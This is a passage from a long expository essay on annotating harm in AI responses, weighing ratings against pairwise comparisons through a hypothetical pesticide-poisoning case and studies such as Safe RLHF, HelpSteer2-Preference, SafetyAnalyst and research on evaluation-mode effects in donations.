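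Yuan and colleagues recruited people to review responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers saw each prompt with two models' responses side by side, in random order. They rated each response from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), using their own judgment of the risk that it would enable harm. They also chose which response was more helpful and which struck the better balance between helpfulness and safety. Reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5's responses as safe (a 2 or 3), compared with 85% of o3's.

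This absolute scale has a threshold, but reviewers use it in joint evaluation, so distinction bias could affect their ratings too. The case for ratings therefore combines two proposals that a developer can accept separately. The threshold argument supports a particular response scale, and the argument from distinction bias supports separate evaluation. In the pesticide case, OpenAI's reviewers would have seen both numbers, but on a four-point scale they might well have given both responses a 0, in which case the data would not have shown the difference they noticed.

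### What other scales measure

A threshold's usefulness depends on its scale, and recent scales measure quite different things. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a safety filter with three "severity levels": safe, controversial and unsafe. "Controversial" means that the content's harmfulness depends on context or that people may disagree about it, not that the harm is moderate. Developers can move the threshold by counting controversial content as unsafe in a strict mode or as safe in a loose one.

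*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses a five-point scale as a training reward, but the scale measures how fully a response carries out a harmful request. Complete instructions for a petty scam and for poisoning a city's water would both score 5.

*SciHazard* (2026), a test of dangerous scientific requests, builds the size of the harm into its formula:

harm = hazard level × (executability + new risk) / 8

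The hazard level runs from 1 to 5. The other two ratings run from 1 to 4 and cover how usable the response is and how much risk it adds. A refusal sets the whole score to zero. A response that gets a 4 on both ratings therefore scores 5 if the request is at the highest hazard level and 2 if it is at level 2. But the hazard level applies to the request, so the two pesticide responses, which answer the same request, would share a level despite the difference in victims.

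*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical benchmark, has experts rate how appropriate each possible action is from 1 to 9, and the rating's distance from the midpoint sets the severity. Recommending an action rated 1 counts as severe harm, and so does failing to recommend one rated 9. This suits a consultation about one patient, but it offers no obvious way to account for the number of victims. Clearer reference cases might make ratings on such scales depend more on how many people are harmed, but a developer can't assume that a score labelled "severity" already reflects that number.

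### When the victims never see the response

Supporters of comparison can reply that the user's experience is the wrong standard for the pesticide case, because the people who drink the water never see either response. If users or annotators who see only one figure react the same way to 300 victims as to 3,000, the developer learns something about their reactions, but the second poisoning still harms ten times as many people.

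Hsee and Zhang limit their advice in a way that supports this reply. They recommend imitating separate evaluation when the goal is to give someone the best experience of a single option, and comparing options when that is more likely to achieve some other goal. Their example is an admissions officer who wants the students with the most academic potential and should look at all the applicants together. A developer who wants to protect people downstream is in much the same position. The case for separate ratings is stronger when the user is the one harmed, for instance when a model humiliates someone who has just described a bereavement.

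The reply depends on the assumption that annotators judge harm to third parties more accurately when they compare, which Hsee and Zhang did not test. It also doesn't answer the threshold argument, because knowing that B is worse than A doesn't show whether A is acceptable. A developer who accepts both points could have annotators rate each response while seeing both, as OpenAI did, on a scale that can distinguish harm to 300 victims from harm to 3,000.

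## The case for using comparisons for order and ratings for level

Supporters of a combined approach think a developer should take the order of responses from comparisons and the level of harm from ratings, then combine the two in one score. Comparing the two pesticide responses shows which is worse, and rating them shows whether either is acceptable. On this view, neither format should overrule the other everywhere, because they measure different things.

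Researchers have built such scores for paintings, for the general quality of AI responses and for harm.

### Ranking paintings and fixing the scale

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 specialists in Chinese painting judge 150 works. The researchers sorted the paintings by subject into three groups of 50 and gave each group to five experts. The experts first rated every painting in their group from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and colour. They could look back at reference paintings for each point on the scale, so they did not rate each work entirely in isolation. After a two-day break, they compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in their group.

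The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. The correlation between each expert's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.777 to 0.923 for comparisons and from 0.714 to 0.870 for ratings. The experts also used the rating scale very differently, despite having reference paintings. Their mean scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, though they didn't all judge the same group of paintings. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of ratings, and another in 81%.

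Each expert made about twelve comparisons for every rating, and having more judgments makes a ranking more stable. To allow for this, the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons of the same 612 pairs. All five experts agreed on 29% of pairs when the comparisons were derived from ratings and 42% when they compared the paintings directly. Familiarity may explain some of the remaining gap, since the experts had already seen every painting before comparing them.

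The researchers combined the two kinds of label in four steps:

1. They chose anchors. For each quality in each group, they looked for two paintings at each of levels 2, 3 and 4 whose ratings the experts agreed on most. They found between three and six.
2. They ranked the paintings with Elo, a method from chess. Every painting starts with 1,500 points. The winner of a comparison takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result is a surprise. Between two ordinary paintings with equal points, the winner takes 16.
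3. They held the anchors near their rated levels. Each anchor has a target, with 400 points between one level and the next. After each pass through the comparisons, an anchor moves 15% of the way back to its target.
4. They converted points into scores from 1 to 5, choosing a and b to fit the anchors' average ratings:

score = 1 + 4 × σ(a × points + b)

If a painting is not an anchor, the comparisons determine where it stands among the anchors. Its own ratings have no direct effect on its final score.

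To see what the anchors contributed, Zhao and colleagues repeated the process with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. The two methods' scores differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale with anchors and 0.28 without them. The order of the paintings was almost identical either way, so the anchors mainly affected the level. This agreement doesn't show that the combined scores are correct, since both methods used the same comparisons and anchors.

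Comparing took about 108 of the project's 115 expert hours, so the researchers tried a less time-consuming version with an AI judge. The judge compared 50 paintings with one another, then compared each of roughly 2,950 others with ten of those 50. This took about 31,000 queries, instead of the 4.5 million needed to compare every pair. The researchers then trained the judge to score single paintings in line with the resulting order. This raised its correlation with the experts' combined scores from 0.50 to 0.71, while training it on its own ratings raised the correlation only to 0.56. Its correlation with the experts' plain average ratings rose less, from 0.46 to 0.62.

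The version without human ratings stretches the points across the scale, so that the lowest painting scores close to 1 and the highest close to 5. That is reasonable for paintings that run from poor to excellent. But if a batch of AI responses were all harmless, the same step would spread them from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful", so a developer would still need real anchors for the scale.

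Choosing anchors by agreement is also risky when annotators judge harm, because they can agree on a rating even though all of them overlooked the number of victims. A response that could poison thousands of people might then become an anchor for moderate harm, and the comparisons would place other responses relative to it.

### Ratings first, comparisons second

Wang and colleagues collected ratings and graded preferences for the same responses, so they could test which kind of data produces a better reward model. They built every reward model from the same language model and tested it on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 tasks in which a reward model should give the better of two responses a higher score. In the safety tasks, one response refuses an unsafe request and the other complies.

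| Training data | Overall score | Safety tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength of preference | 91.5 | 90.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 | 93.2 |
| Ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 | 94.3 |
| Weighted comparisons, then ratings | 92.2 | 91.5 |
| Ratings, then the same ratings turned into comparisons | 92.9 | 94.6 |

Ratings and comparisons did about equally well on their own, as long as training accounted for the strength of each preference. Training on ratings and then on comparisons did best. Turning the existing ratings into comparisons brought no improvement, so the annotators' own comparisons evidently added new information. One reason may be that a five-point scale is coarse. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

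The gain was less than one point, however, and the researchers used RewardBench scores to choose which saved version of each model to report. On the safety tasks, the combined model did slightly worse than the one trained on ratings alone. A further step, which exaggerated the changes from the second round of training, raised the combined model's safety score to 95.1, above that of the ratings-only model, and its overall score to 94.1. The training data contained no unsafe content, so the experiment is weak evidence about harm.

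The combined model's scores also no longer showed a response's level of helpfulness on the rating scale. A model trained on ratings predicts helpfulness from 0 to 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The final combined model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. Wang and colleagues recommend models trained on ratings for filtering data by a fixed threshold, and models trained on comparisons for RLHF. A developer who wanted both order and level would have to keep both the combined model and the one trained on ratings.

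Their annotators saw both responses while rating them, so the experiment tests two response scales within joint evaluation. It can't show how well comparisons combine with ratings from separate evaluation, where preference reversals are most likely.

The final model ranked first among more than 140 on RewardBench in October 2024. Some developers have since kept the signals apart. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, for example, trained with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. Some scoring models have also begun to write out their reasoning. In 2024, Wang and colleagues' models that wrote a justification before choosing did worse than those that only gave scores, but Zhao and colleagues' 2026 model wrote out its reasoning before scoring a painting.

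### A cost model with a zero point

*Safe RLHF* describes a harm score that combines rankings with safety labels. Annotators first labelled each response safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and unsafe otherwise. They then ranked responses to the same prompt by harmlessness and, separately, by helpfulness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings together with the safety labels.

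Let C be the cost that the model gives a response, w the more harmful response in a pair and l the less harmful one. Let s be +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The loss for the pair is:

loss = −log σ(C(w) − C(l)) − log σ(s_w × C(w)) − log σ(s_l × C(l))

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, and the other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. The researchers point out that each safety label works like one more comparison, against an imaginary response on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero.

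In the pesticide pair, both responses are unsafe and B is worse. Costs of 1 for A and 2 for B give a loss of 0.31 + 0.13 + 0.31 = 0.75. Costs of −9 and −8 fit the comparison equally well, but the safety labels raise their loss to 0.31 + 8.00 + 9.00 = 17.31. The labels fix the zero point but don't determine how far above zero an unsafe response belongs.

Training maximizes the language model's helpfulness reward minus a penalty, λ × C. The multiplier λ rises when the average cost is above a set limit and falls when it is below. After three rounds, the share of harmful responses to test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%. Harmlessness improved much less when the researchers replaced the cost model with a classifier that had learned only whether responses were safe. Learning the order of harms therefore seems to have helped, at least for the small 2023 model they trained.

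The limit applies to the average cost, though, because the researchers couldn't guarantee that every response would meet it. A response with a cost of 3 and another with a cost of −3 average to zero, so a model could meet the limit while still giving some dangerous answers. This weakens the main reason for collecting an absolute label.

The later PKU-SafeRLHF dataset adds three severity levels. Ji and colleagues define them by the size of the impact and by who would have to deal with it:

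| Level | Impact | Who must respond | Example from public health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight discomfort or a limited effect on society, within the law | The people affected | Spreading colds |
| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, or even death, usually without severe long-term effects | Government or professional agencies | Discharging toxic waste without permission |
| Severe | Large-scale casualties or other extreme damage to groups | National or international bodies | Polluting major national water sources |

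Both pesticide responses resemble the toxic waste example, so they would probably both count as moderate despite the difference in victims.

The cost model is trained only on the safe or unsafe labels and the comparisons, not on these severity levels. Ji and colleagues used the levels to train a separate filter, which identified them with 85% accuracy. They also checked the cost model against safety grades from human annotators. Costs rose as the grades got worse, and a cost of zero marked the boundary between safe and unsafe. This suggests that a combined score can measure level, but it doesn't show that the score reflects how many people a response would harm.

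### Work built on Safe RLHF

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 keeps the cost model and changes how training limits the cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF can't guarantee that the trained model meets its cost limit, and adds a high-probability guarantee. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a fixed penalty in place of the adjustable multiplier. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points to the memory and computing needed to train three models. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model writes. As recently as August 2026, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* used the original project's cost model and data in an experiment on a very small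 language model.

Order and level can give different impressions of progress. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), the new method's responses beat a baseline on harmlessness 82.1% of the time, against 76.5% for Safe RLHF, but the two methods' average costs were almost equal, at −3.03 and −2.97.

The zero point also depends on the policy behind the labels. *CourtGuard* (2026) found that some safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF changed under a stricter policy. Most were for borderline responses that gave neutral facts that could still help someone do harm. This may be a practical reason to collect the two labels separately. A developer who tightens a policy could relabel which responses are acceptable and keep the comparisons, as long as the new policy doesn't also change which harms count as worse.

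### When order and level conflict

The main objection to combining the formats is that ratings also imply an order, which can conflict with the comparisons. Suppose annotators rate Response A at 6 and Response B at 5, but pick B as worse when they see both. Taking the order from the comparison means that B must score higher than A. If the developer blocks every response above 5.5, raising B to 6.5 blocks both responses, lowering A to 4.5 blocks neither, and swapping the two ratings blocks only B. The developer can't settle the order without also affecting the level, so combining the formats still requires a rule for how much to rely on each when they conflict.

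In Zhao and colleagues' method, the comparisons override the ratings unless one of the items is an anchor. If neither pesticide response is an anchor, B will end up above A and their own ratings will have no effect. If A is an anchor, the comparisons move its score away from its rating, and each pass pulls it back with a strength of 15%. That percentage affects A's final score, but the researchers chose it to get stable scores for paintings, not to decide which format deserves more trust.

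HelpSteer2-Preference trains its model on ratings first and comparisons second, so the comparisons make the final adjustments to its scores. The reverse order did worse, but Wang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in scale. A model trained first on comparisons gives scores far outside the range of the ratings, so the second round begins with very large errors. The result therefore doesn't show that comparisons are more trustworthy. The researchers also removed many difficult cases before training, including pairs with no clear overall winner and pairs where annotators judged neither response valid. A project that treated harm in the same way might lose the pesticide pair, since both responses are unacceptable.

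Safe RLHF mostly avoids the conflict by asking annotators only to label each response safe or unsafe, rather than rate how harmful it is. Both pesticide responses are unsafe, so their labels fit either order and the comparison decides which is worse. The two kinds of judgement conflict only if annotators pick B as more harmful but label A unsafe and B safe. The loss has no rule that favours either kind. For that pair alone, it is smallest when both costs are zero, where each of the three terms is 0.69. The model would then place both responses on the boundary between safe and unsafe, and learn neither the order nor the level. In practice, it would also learn from similar responses, which would determine whether the comparison or the labels prevailed.

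According to *BSO*, SafeDPO, a simpler method derived from Safe RLHF, reverses any pair in which people preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, so the safety label overrides the comparison. When both responses are unsafe, the method keeps the original preference. These comparisons record which response people preferred, not which was more harmful, but a developer could apply the same rule to judgments of harm.

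Supporters of combining can answer that a sensible default is to believe the comparison about order and the rating about level. But this assumes that people judge the order of harms better when they see them together, which is what the first view was meant to prove. If annotators rated A higher because they think that lying to an inspector makes a response worse, following the default discards a considered opinion. The combined approach is easier to defend when both formats give the same order and the rating only adds whether the responses are acceptable. When they give opposite orders, the developer still has to decide which one to believe, or whether the annotators have a settled view.

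## The case that neither answer is a settled preference

On the fourth view, annotators may have no opinion about which pesticide response is worse until the developer asks. The three views so far depend on the opinion already existing, so that the developer only needs the right format to measure it. Few people have ever had to decide whether telling someone to lie to an inspector is worse than endangering another 2,700 people. When asked, they may put together a judgment from whatever stands out at that moment, which psychologists call a constructed preference. If the number stands out in a pair and the lie stands out in a single response, an annotator can sincerely give a different answer in each format without having held either opinion beforehand.

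### Answers that express an attitude

Some economists measure the value of a lake or a species by asking people how much they would pay to protect it. They treat the answers as preferences, which should follow consistent rules. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argued that the answers express attitudes instead. The core of an attitude is an emotional reaction to one thing, which people can express as a payment, a rating or a frown.

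The evidence for this view is that very different questions produce similar rankings. In one study, 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco museum judged some of 37 public problems. Each visitor used one of four measures: a payment, political support, the satisfaction they would get from contributing, or the problem's importance. The four rankings correlated at 0.76 to 0.87. In another study, 899 adults judged companies whose products had injured people. Rankings by outrage, deserved punishment and damages in dollars correlated at 0.80 to 0.92. These figures compare group averages, so individuals may be less consistent.

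The results fit Lemli and Landy's finding that choices and ratings of medical programmes gave similar answers. But the feeling behind the answers may not depend on the size of the harm. In a related experiment, people found a company's conduct equally outrageous whether the harm was severe or mild, although severity affected how much they wanted to punish the company. Annotators who read "How harmful is this response?" as a question about the assistant's behaviour might rate their outrage without considering the number of victims.

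A person's attitude toward something also depends on what they compare it with. Kahneman and colleagues asked 100 museum visitors about fishing with cyanide, which damages coral reefs, and about a rise in a cancer called myeloma among the elderly. Some visitors judged the reefs first and others the cancer. Before the second judgment, the researchers told them to consider both problems.

| Average importance | Judged first | Judged second, with both in mind |
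|---|---|---|
| Coral reefs | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Myeloma | 3.24 | 4.26 |

People judged the reefs more important when they considered them first, but favoured the cancer once they had both in mind. If people have a fixed preference, this reversal is an anomaly. It is unsurprising on the attitude account, because people's separate reactions to two things need not predict which they will favour when they compare them. The reversal did not extend to money. In a second study, people offered more to fight the cancer whether it came first or second, and the comparison widened the gap.

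People can still have moral views on this account. Annotators may have a firm and widely shared reaction to poisoning a stream, yet lack a ready answer when one response endangers more people and the other includes a lie.

### Choosing a format by its purpose

Sunstein collected an example that closely resembles the pesticide pair. One candidate for Congress would create 5,000 jobs but has been convicted of a minor crime. Another would create 1,000 jobs and has no convictions. People tend to value the second candidate more when they see each one alone, and the first more when they see both together.

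Sunstein considers it far too simple to trust the joint judgment just because it rests on more information. Like Hsee and Zhang, he warns that joint evaluation can give too much weight to a feature that hardly affects anyone's experience. Either mode can also be used to manipulate people. Someone could make Response A look mild by showing it beside B, or get annotators to overlook B's 3,000 victims by showing B alone.

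Sunstein concludes that neither mode is reliable and that the right approach depends on the goal, such as deterring harm or improving consumers' welfare. "Global" evaluation, with all the relevant options in view, would be much better in the right circumstances but is often infeasible. An annotator can't consider every harmful response a model might produce.

A developer who prefers comparisons because the goal is to protect as many people as possible has already decided that the number of people harmed matters. The annotators' answers can then help apply that decision, but they are no longer independent evidence for it.

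### Whether inconsistency is a fault

Legal scholars have disputed whether people's judgments need to fit together. In *Is Incoherence Outrageous?*, Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2002) replied to three commentaries on their coherence test, which checks whether people would revise separate judgments after seeing them together.

Mark Kelman, one of the critics, argued that people make some judgments better without a global perspective. A parent deciding how to respond to a child's lie, for instance, may gain little from comparing it with fraud. Kelman also argued that treating like cases alike is only one value, which a legal system might sacrifice to avoid punishments that are too harsh or too lenient. Sunstein and colleagues largely agreed. They denied having called judgments within a category irrational, and they accepted that a coherent system can be pervasively unjust. They wanted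 only to correct the most obvious anomalies.

Cary Coglianese objected that apparent inconsistencies can have good explanations. For example, a federal penalty of $20,000 for injuring birds and $10,000 for exposing workers to danger may be sensible if employers also face penalties under state law, or if the government rarely enforces the law on birds. An annotator's reversal could have a similar explanation. Lying to the inspector might delay discovery of the leak, so people drink the water for longer. An annotator may think of this when reading Response A alone, then lose sight of it when a larger number appears beside it. The developer would have to ask for the annotator's reasons to learn whether this happened.

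In the third commentary, Theodore Eisenberg, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Martin Wells pointed out that punitive damages are fairly predictable. The compensation in a case explains 46–47% of the variation in punitive awards, measured on a logarithmic scale. Sunstein and colleagues answered that predictable awards can still be incoherent. Compensation is typically larger for commercial fraud than for personal injury. If juries base punitive damages on compensation, they will predictably punish fraud more heavily, even when people consider the injury more outrageous.

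In *The outrage heuristic* (2024), Sunstein reports that groups of six people gave similar ratings of outrage in injury cases. But he also argues that people who judge by outrage are likely to produce patterns they would reject if they saw them. High agreement among annotators therefore doesn't show that their ratings are consistent with their comparisons. Developers also can't count on annotators to fix the inconsistency. Sunstein and colleagues think that people seldom look for incoherence across categories and aren't greatly troubled when someone points it out.

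### Testing for a stable opinion

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four types:

| Type | What lies behind the answer | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no opinion but has to answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator builds a judgment from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
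| Measurement artifact | The annotator misunderstands the task or isn't paying attention | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, though it may still be forming | Train on it |

They propose four consistency tests to tell these apart:

- *Temporal consistency* means giving the same answer when the same item returns later.
- *Framing consistency* means giving the same answer when only the wording changes.
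- *Order consistency* means giving the same answer when the order of presentation changes.
- *Cross-item consistency* means taking a coherent position across items that involve the same value.

None of these tests would catch annotators who each apply their own meaning of "harmful" consistently.

The researchers tested whether ratings were consistent over time using PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI responses. They examined 44 cases where someone gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored the reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference. Because they selected only inconsistent ratings, these numbers don't show how common each type is overall.

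For framing, they used the harm ratings from PluriHarms, which run from 0 to 100. On three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One participant gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and participants rated the first reactor prompt 15 points higher on average, so they may have seen a difference that the researcher did not. The averages for the other two pairs were almost identical.

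### What happened without the inconsistent annotators

The paper's most striking result is that removing inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by about 13 points out of 100. The researchers identified those annotators in four steps:

1. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy. The researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed.
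2. For each theme in which an annotator had rated at least five prompts, they calculated the variance of that annotator's ratings.
3. They divided this by the variance they would expect from the same number of prompts drawn at random from all of the annotator's ratings. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings vary as much within a theme as across themes.
4. They split the annotators at the median ratio and treated those above it as inconsistent.

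The paper's appendix makes both headline figures less dramatic. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves' average ratings, so removing the inconsistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.5 points.

To label each prompt as harmful or not, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote, with a cutoff of 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed 17 labels, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed 11. The 18.6% appears to add these together, as 28 of 150 prompts. The 17 labels that changed when the inconsistent annotators were removed are about 11% of the prompts. Even that may be high for ordinary data, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, whose labels flip easily.

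Variance within a theme is also a flawed measure of inconsistency. Suppose five prompts about polluted water would harm anywhere from a few people to tens of thousands. One annotator rates them all at 80. Another rates them at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, in line with the number of victims. The first annotator's variance is 0 and the second's is 800. If their other ratings vary equally, the ratio will make the second annotator look less consistent. Because PluriHarms prompts were meant to differ in harmfulness, the filter could remove people who respond to severity and keep those who judge by topic.

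The result also doesn't show whether comparisons are more stable than ratings, because the harm data contained no comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete responses can be a more direct task, and that annotators probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Testing each format separately would also miss the reversal in the pesticide case, because an annotator who always picks B in pairs but always gives A the higher rating when judging them separately would pass the temporal test in both formats. To detect the reversal, developers would have to give the same person both tasks, with enough time between them.

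Unstable answers can still be useful. If an annotator picks B 75% of the time, the developer could reasonably train on that as a weak preference. The researchers agree, provided the variation reflects relevant considerations and not a lack of opinion or a change in wording. They estimate that a basic check, repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 project, would cost another $250. They leave open whether acting on the results would improve a reward model.

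### Recording facts and weighing them by rule

A developer who distrusts both answers could stop asking which response is worse overall and instead have annotators or models record how many people a response affects, how badly, and how likely the harm is. An explicit rule would then weigh those facts. *SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar system, which judges requests to an AI model by considering what might happen if the model complied.

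Language models first list the people or groups who could be affected, the actions that might harm or benefit them, and the possible effects. They label each effect by likelihood, extent (in four levels from minor to major) and whether it is immediate. The system then calculates:

harmfulness = sum over all effects of (action weight × likelihood weight × extent weight × immediacy weight)

Benefits count as negative, and a total above zero marks the request as unsafe. A question about how phishing scams work totaled −0.05, so the system narrowly classified it as safe. Anyone who disagreed could see which effects produced that number and argue for different weights.

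The developers fitted the system's 28 weights to 500 prompts labeled harmful or benign. In the fitted system, a benefit counts 7.59% as much as a harm. The top three levels of extent received equal weight, so the system treats a catastrophic effect like a significant one. When the developers shuffled the extent labels, the system's accuracy score on one test fell only from 90.9 to 90.7. Shuffling the likelihood labels lowered it to 82.0. One likely reason is that a harmful-or-benign label doesn't show how harmful something is, so the weights had little opportunity to reflect severity.

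The same method, applied to the pesticide responses, could well rank A as worse. Each analysis would probably list the people who drink the water as one group, whether there were 300 or 3,000. The extent levels combine how widespread, lasting and treatable a harm is, but they include no headcount. If both poisonings received the same labels, they would add the same amount to the total, and A would get an extra penalty for the lie.

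A developer who wants numbers to matter therefore has to put them in the rule. One invented version is:

harm = (number of people)^a × severity × likelihood + penalty for lying

Suppose severity and likelihood are the same for both responses, and poisoning one person counts as 1. The exponent a then determines how much the number of victims matters:

| Exponent a | Poisoning in A | Poisoning in B | Penalty for lying above which A is worse |
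|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 3,000 | 2,700 |
| 0.5 | 17.3 | 54.8 | 37 |
| 0.1 | 1.77 | 2.23 | 0.46 |

But someone still has to choose the exponent and the penalty, and asking people for these values brings back the original problem. Fitting the rule to separate ratings would probably give the lie more influence, and fitting it to comparisons would give the number more. Asking directly how many poisonings are as bad as one lie isn't neutral either, because filling in a balancing figure led Lemli and Landy's participants to give more weight to lives.

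People may not even multiply severity by scale, as the rule does. In unpublished research that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people judged declines in the populations of various animals. Their concern for the species and the size of the decline had separate effects that added together.

When Li and colleagues later fitted SafetyAnalyst's weights to average PluriHarms ratings, its predictions were off by 0.361 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random guesses were off by 0.386, and GPT-4.1, a general language model given no examples, was off by 0.263. A supporter of explicit rules can argue that unstable ratings are the wrong target, but then needs another reason to trust the weights.

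A developer could set the weights as a matter of policy after open discussion, but discussion can change opinions as well as reveal them. Sunstein describes a study of about 3,000 people in which members of six-person juries first rated how severely to punish a defendant, on a scale from 0 to 8. Juries with a median rating of 4 or more usually settled on a harsher punishment than the median, and juries with a lower median usually settled on a milder one.

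People can also dispute the facts. Those who checked SafetyAnalyst's work found 70% of its extent labels reasonable but only 54% of the harmful effects it identified plausible. It also failed to recognise the physical danger in a request to persuade parents to feed honey to infants. Its developers warn that adding up harms and benefits won't be enough for safe decisions, partly because some values may not be measurable on a common scale.

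With an explicit rule, a developer can at least see which disagreements matter. At an exponent of 0.5, A is worse only if the lie is more than 37 times as bad as poisoning one person, which many people would reject. At 0.1, the lie needs to be only about half as bad as poisoning one person. The developer could try a range of weights, accept the rankings that stay the same across the range, and ask people only about the weights that change the other rankings.

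## Does comparison make people respond to how many are harmed and how badly?

The case for comparison depends on whether annotators give more weight to 3,000 victims when they can also see a response with 300. If they don't, a developer has little reason to let comparisons overrule ratings. The relevant experiments mostly measured donations, where a larger number means more people or animals helped. One measured punishments for companies, and none used harmful AI responses.

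### Numbers seen alone

Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. Separate groups read that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds were dying each year. Hsee and colleagues report average answers of $80, $78 and $88, so the group told of 200,000 deaths offered only 10% more than the group told of 2,000.

The amounts people offered barely changed with the number of birds, even allowing for the fact that people can only pay so much and wouldn't be expected to offer $8,000 for the largest number. Hsee and colleagues think this is a problem of evaluability, because few people know how many bird deaths would count as a lot. They predict that the number would matter more to people who saw all three figures, but the bird study didn't test this, so it is evidence only about separate evaluation.

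Other experiments support the prediction. Hsee and colleagues cite work by Frederick and Fischhoff, who found that people responded much more to the size of a benefit when each person valued several sizes than when each valued one. Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, describes a 2013 experiment in which people who saw only one figure offered no more to help 200 polar bears than to help 100. People who saw both figures offered almost twice as much for the 200.

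### One child or seven

Human victims can produce a stranger result, in which a larger number draws less help. In an experiment by Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*, 185 students in Jerusalem had just earned 20 shekels for another study and could donate some of it to sick children. They saw the names, ages and photographs of one child, of a group of seven, or of both. The treatment cost the same in total for the one child as for the whole group. The average donations, in shekels, were:

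| | To the one child | To the group of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw one appeal | 9.50 | 5.60 |
| Students saw both and could give to either or both | 2.45 | 3.04 |
| Students saw both and could give to only one | 2.29 | 5.29 |

Students who saw only one appeal gave significantly more when it was for a single child than when it was for a group. Those who saw both appeals no longer favored the child. They gave slightly more to the group, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .46), and 20 of the 37 who gave anything gave the same amount to each. Students clearly favored the group only when they had to choose between the two. In that condition, 43 of 62 picked the group, although about a third of the 62 donated nothing.

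Seeing both appeals therefore removed a bias against the larger number, and having to choose accounted for the rest of the shift toward the group. This supports pairwise comparisons more than ratings made with both responses in view. The averages also suggest that students didn't come to value the group more. The group received 5.60 shekels when shown alone and never more than that when shown beside the child, while donations to the child fell by about three quarters. Kogut and Ritov warn against reading much into such differences, because the three tasks put different limits on what students could give.

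People may not reliably care more about one victim than about several. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated, with 2,003 Americans, an experiment from a companion paper by Kogut and Ritov. Average willingness to contribute was 2.75 for one identified child and 2.72 for eight. This fits the bird study, since seven more children made almost no difference. The replication used only separate evaluation, so it does not test the shift between modes.

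Some recent studies have found that the number of victims does matter. Majumder and colleagues list one in which people donated larger proportions when more children were affected, and another in which three adults received more help than one. In separate evaluation, then, the number of victims sometimes has no effect and sometimes has a small one.

### Lives saved and overhead costs

Donors choosing between charities face a trade-off much like the one in the pesticide pair. One charity may save more lives for the same money, while another spends a smaller share on administration. In *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* (Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues, 2014), people who saw one charity at a time strongly favoured low overheads, while those who saw two together based their donations on cost-effectiveness. People can approve of low overheads without knowing anything about other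 charities, just as they can approve of the honest response to the inspector on its own.

Spiteri (2022), in *Does the evaluability bias hold when giving to animal charities?*, repeated this experiment with animal charities added and found the same shift towards cost-effectiveness. Among the results here that compare the influence of the amount of good done with that of an attribute that is easier to judge, this is the best replicated, though FORRT's entry on *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* lists only Spiteri's replication.

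In a further study, Caviola and colleagues found that people seem to value low overheads for their own sake, as well as caring about lives. An annotator may likewise object to the lie as such, and not just because it is easier to judge than the number of victims.

### Two patients more or fewer

Erlandsson varied both the number of patients and the evaluation mode in ten studies with 9,187 participants recruited online. Participants read about imaginary medical projects with equal budgets. Some rated one project from 0 to 100, some rated two side by side, and some had to choose between two. The projects in each pair differed in one respect other than number, such as whether the patients were children or adults. In half of the pairs, both projects treated the same number of patients. In the other half, the first project treated two fewer, either four against six or one against three.

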